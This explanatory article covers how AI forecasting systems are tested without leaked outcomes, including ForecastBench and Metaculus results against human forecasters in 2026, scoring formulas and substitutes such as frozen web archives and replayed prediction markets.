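If a tester records a model's forecast before the outcome exists, neither the training data nor a web search can contain the answer, even if the developer misreported the training cutoff. The outcome also can't have influenced the choice of questions. Such live tests are the strongest control against temporal leakage. Their main drawback is the wait for results, so researchers have also built faster substitutes, but each prevents only some kinds of leakage.

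### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a live benchmark with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when entrants submit their forecasts. Zhang and Stadie later used its archived forecasts to estimate GPT-5.5's leakage.

According to Epoch AI, software collects new questions and outcomes every night and draws new question rounds on a rolling basis. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For dataset questions, a program fills templates with figures from ACLED (armed conflicts), FRED and DBnomics (economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia.

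*AIA Forecaster* criticises the relevance of some questions, such as those about professional chess players' ratings. Wikipedia lists such ratings and regularly updates them. But a question generated from Wikipedia can't leak its answer in a live test, because nobody has yet made the edit that will settle the question.

The first results appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of an entrant's dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Entrants join the main tournament leaderboard 50 days after submitting. They may use search tools, extra training or several models at once, so the leaderboard ranks whole forecasting systems.

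ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index on which higher is better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives the formula for the index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. A perfect forecaster gets 100.

### The standings in 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 the superforecasters were clearly ahead. On market questions they had an index score of 80.3 and the best AI system had 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

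By July the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The AI company Lightning Rod reported that the superforecasters were still first overall in early July, with an index of 69.3. But the institute found no significant difference between them and the systems from Cassi (p = 0.41), xAI (0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions) or Google DeepMind (0.14).

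The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters, and they cover different questions. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, as Metaculus describes, 173 bots entered a tournament with 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The ten bots that did best on the other questions formed a team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bot team's score was:

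Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

For example, if the bots gave the event 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots scored −18.2. A score of zero means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for six seasons:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
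| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%. The summer result is a statistical tie, but its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could really have been a little better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

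People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August, a bot led the summer Cup, followed by two humans (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When that Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

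One win over fifty questions could easily be luck, but the same systems keep doing well, which is stronger evidence of skill. Cassi's system ranked first among AI systems on ForecastBench, sixth of 173 in the spring bot tournament and fourth in the Cup in August. These systems are specialised, however, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

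### What this means for the claims of 2024

Phan and colleagues announced in September 2024 that their bot FiveThirtyNine was superhuman, based on a backtest with a doubtful cutoff and a leaky search tool. That same quarter, the best bots in Metaculus's live tournament did significantly worse than professional forecasters. FiveThirtyNine's ability remains uncertain, because the backtest compared it with the Metaculus crowd, not with professionals. But the live result makes it unlikely that AI systems in general had caught up with the best human forecasters.

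Clean tests in 2026 show that the best systems forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. The 2024 backtest is still poor evidence of skill, because it would probably have given the bot a high score even if the bot had none. Its flaws don't undermine the 2026 results, because those forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, partly by citing Metaculus's reports that professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin". That finding fits the results up to mid-2025, but not those from 2026.

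### What live tests leave open

Waiting for outcomes limits what a live test can cover. ForecastBench's 50 days and Metaculus's season of a few months favour short-term questions, so parity on these is weak evidence of parity on forecasts five years ahead. Developers may also change their systems during a test. Metaculus lets outside entrants update their bots during a season, so a bot's final score may combine the results of several models.

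The question sets are also small, and often smaller than they look. If share prices fall sharply, that one event can settle dozens of questions in the same direction. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between forecasters' score differences on them. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number of questions is about 17. Metaculus gave less weight to some related questions in the bot tournament, but every question the professionals answered counted equally.

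A live benchmark that runs continuously also gives systems repeated chances to get lucky. Developers enter many systems on ForecastBench every two weeks, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be 64%. This is a good reason not to rely on the first system to beat the human score, but it can't explain why the bot team improved so much against the professionals.

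A live test also can't distinguish a system that forecasts well from one that copies a crowd forecast. ForecastBench takes its market questions from public sites, so a system can look up the current probability and submit it. The score then measures the traders' skill, though this isn't leakage, because the probability is legitimate information from before the outcome.

Seeing a market price helps a model substantially even if the model doesn't copy it exactly. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* cites a finding by AIA Forecaster's developers that showing the market price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between that model and a system that could search. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts until the tournament ends so that bots can't copy them, but a bot might still find a prediction market on the same event.

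### Scoring the improvement on the crowd

One proposal is to give credit only for doing better than the crowd. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a live benchmark that compares each forecast with the market price at the submission deadline. The systems don't trade, so their forecasts don't move that price. Using the price at the deadline also prevents a system from gaining an advantage over the market by waiting for later news.

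Zhang and Stadie's measure of improvement, the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, shows how this works. A system that copies the crowd scores exactly zero. For any other forecast, the expected score is:

Expected improvement = (*c* − *π*)² − (*p* − *π*)²

Here *c* is the crowd forecast, *p* is the model's forecast and *π* is the true probability. Suppose the crowd says 70% and the model says 80%. On average, the model gains 0.01 if the true probability is 80% and loses 0.01 if it is 70%. Departing from the crowd therefore helps only when the model's forecast is closer than the crowd's to the true probability.

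Subtracting the crowd's score moves the zero point but doesn't change the ranking when all entrants answer the same questions, because everyone loses the same amount. A system that copied the crowd would score zero and still rank above every system that did worse than the crowd. The useful comparison is between each system's score and zero, and it takes many questions. In the example with a true probability of 80%, the model would need about 250 independent questions like that one for its expected gain to be two standard errors above zero.

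### Faster substitutes

A tester who can't wait has to close the leaks separately:

| Method | Leak it closes | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive of web pages | Later pages and edits; hindsight in the ranking, if the ranking uses only the archive | Memorised outcomes; choice of questions |
| Hindcast's replay of prediction markets | Later posts found by search | Memorised outcomes; choice of questions |
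| Buffer after the reported cutoff | Memorised outcomes, if the buffer is long enough | Search results; choice of questions |
| Only outcomes from after the model's release | All outcomes memorised in training | Search results; choice of questions |

A frozen archive avoids the failures of date-filtered search because it contains only copies saved before the as-of date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes FABench, which has 287 questions with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Its archive holds about 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl had copied by then, plus 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. The search tool ranks pages by keywords, using word counts only from the archive.

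Hindsight can still affect how search results are ranked in some frozen collections. BTF-2, another forecasting benchmark, ranks results with a live Google search before dropping pages that aren't in its collection, and its developers acknowledge this problem.

FABench's results suggest that an archive can supply most of what a forecaster needs. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was 0.209 without tools, 0.180 with the archive and 0.174 with web search. In the web search condition, another model checked each page for later information. All eight models did slightly better with web search than with the archive. The web may have had more useful pages, but some later information could also have got past the check.

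On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six of the eight models came within three index points of the market when they used both sources. This agrees with the live results, although some of these markets were thinly traded, which makes them easier to match.

Even with a frozen archive, the questions themselves can be contaminated. AI agents wrote most of FABench's questions, and some of those agents could search the open web after the outcomes were known.

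### Hindcast's replay of prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions against an archive of Reddit discussions. The archive has about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, dating from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the model can read only what people posted before the as-of date, which is the day before the market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first.

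Nine open models each answered 216 questions five times with the archive and five times without it. The archive improved the average Brier score of eight models, but the ninth, a small reasoning model, got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. Qwen3-32B had the best score with the archive, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Even with the archive, three of the nine models did worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

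Uncontaminated evidence can also mislead models. On entertainment questions, mostly about whether a song would reach number one, the models often took fans' enthusiasm as evidence of success. Without the archive, they had usually answered "no", correctly.

Ye and colleagues write that Hindcast closes both the search leak and the memory leak, but the archive controls only what a model can look up. They avoided memorised outcomes by using models from before the test period. Testing a newer model would require newer questions and newer posts in the archive.

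The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. Ye and colleagues used a language model to check whether Reddit posts from before each market closed supported the correct answer, and kept only questions with strong support. This favours questions where reading the archive helps, so the benefit is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Ye and colleagues also balanced the outcomes, choosing 106 questions that resolved "yes" and 110 that resolved "no", although 83% of the original markets had resolved "no". A forecaster who knew this rate and always gave "yes" a 17% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.14 on the original markets but 0.35 on the selected ones. The scores therefore can't show how well a model would do on Polymarket as a whole. The researchers designed the test to compare models with the market price, but they don't report the market's own Brier score.

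### Buffers and release dates

Neither archive can remove what a model learned in training, so the dates of the questions matter as well. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after the training cutoff, which may be too short for some models. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but OpenAI lists data for it collected as late as 6 August, so a three-month buffer would end a week too early.

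FABench's as-of date is only two months after that cutoff, and some of its questions had probably resolved by 6 August. Given its score without tools, GPT-6 Astra probably hadn't memorised many of the outcomes, but it could have memorised a few.

The release date is a safer limit, but it has to be the release date of the exact version tested, since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, this limit is only four weeks later than the last listed data collection.

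A tester could combine this limit with a frozen archive and choose questions that were already open on an as-of date after the model's release. Once the questions resolve, the test is almost as free of contamination as a live one, and the tester can repeat it with different prompts or search tools without waiting again. To test a model released after those outcomes, the tester would need new questions.
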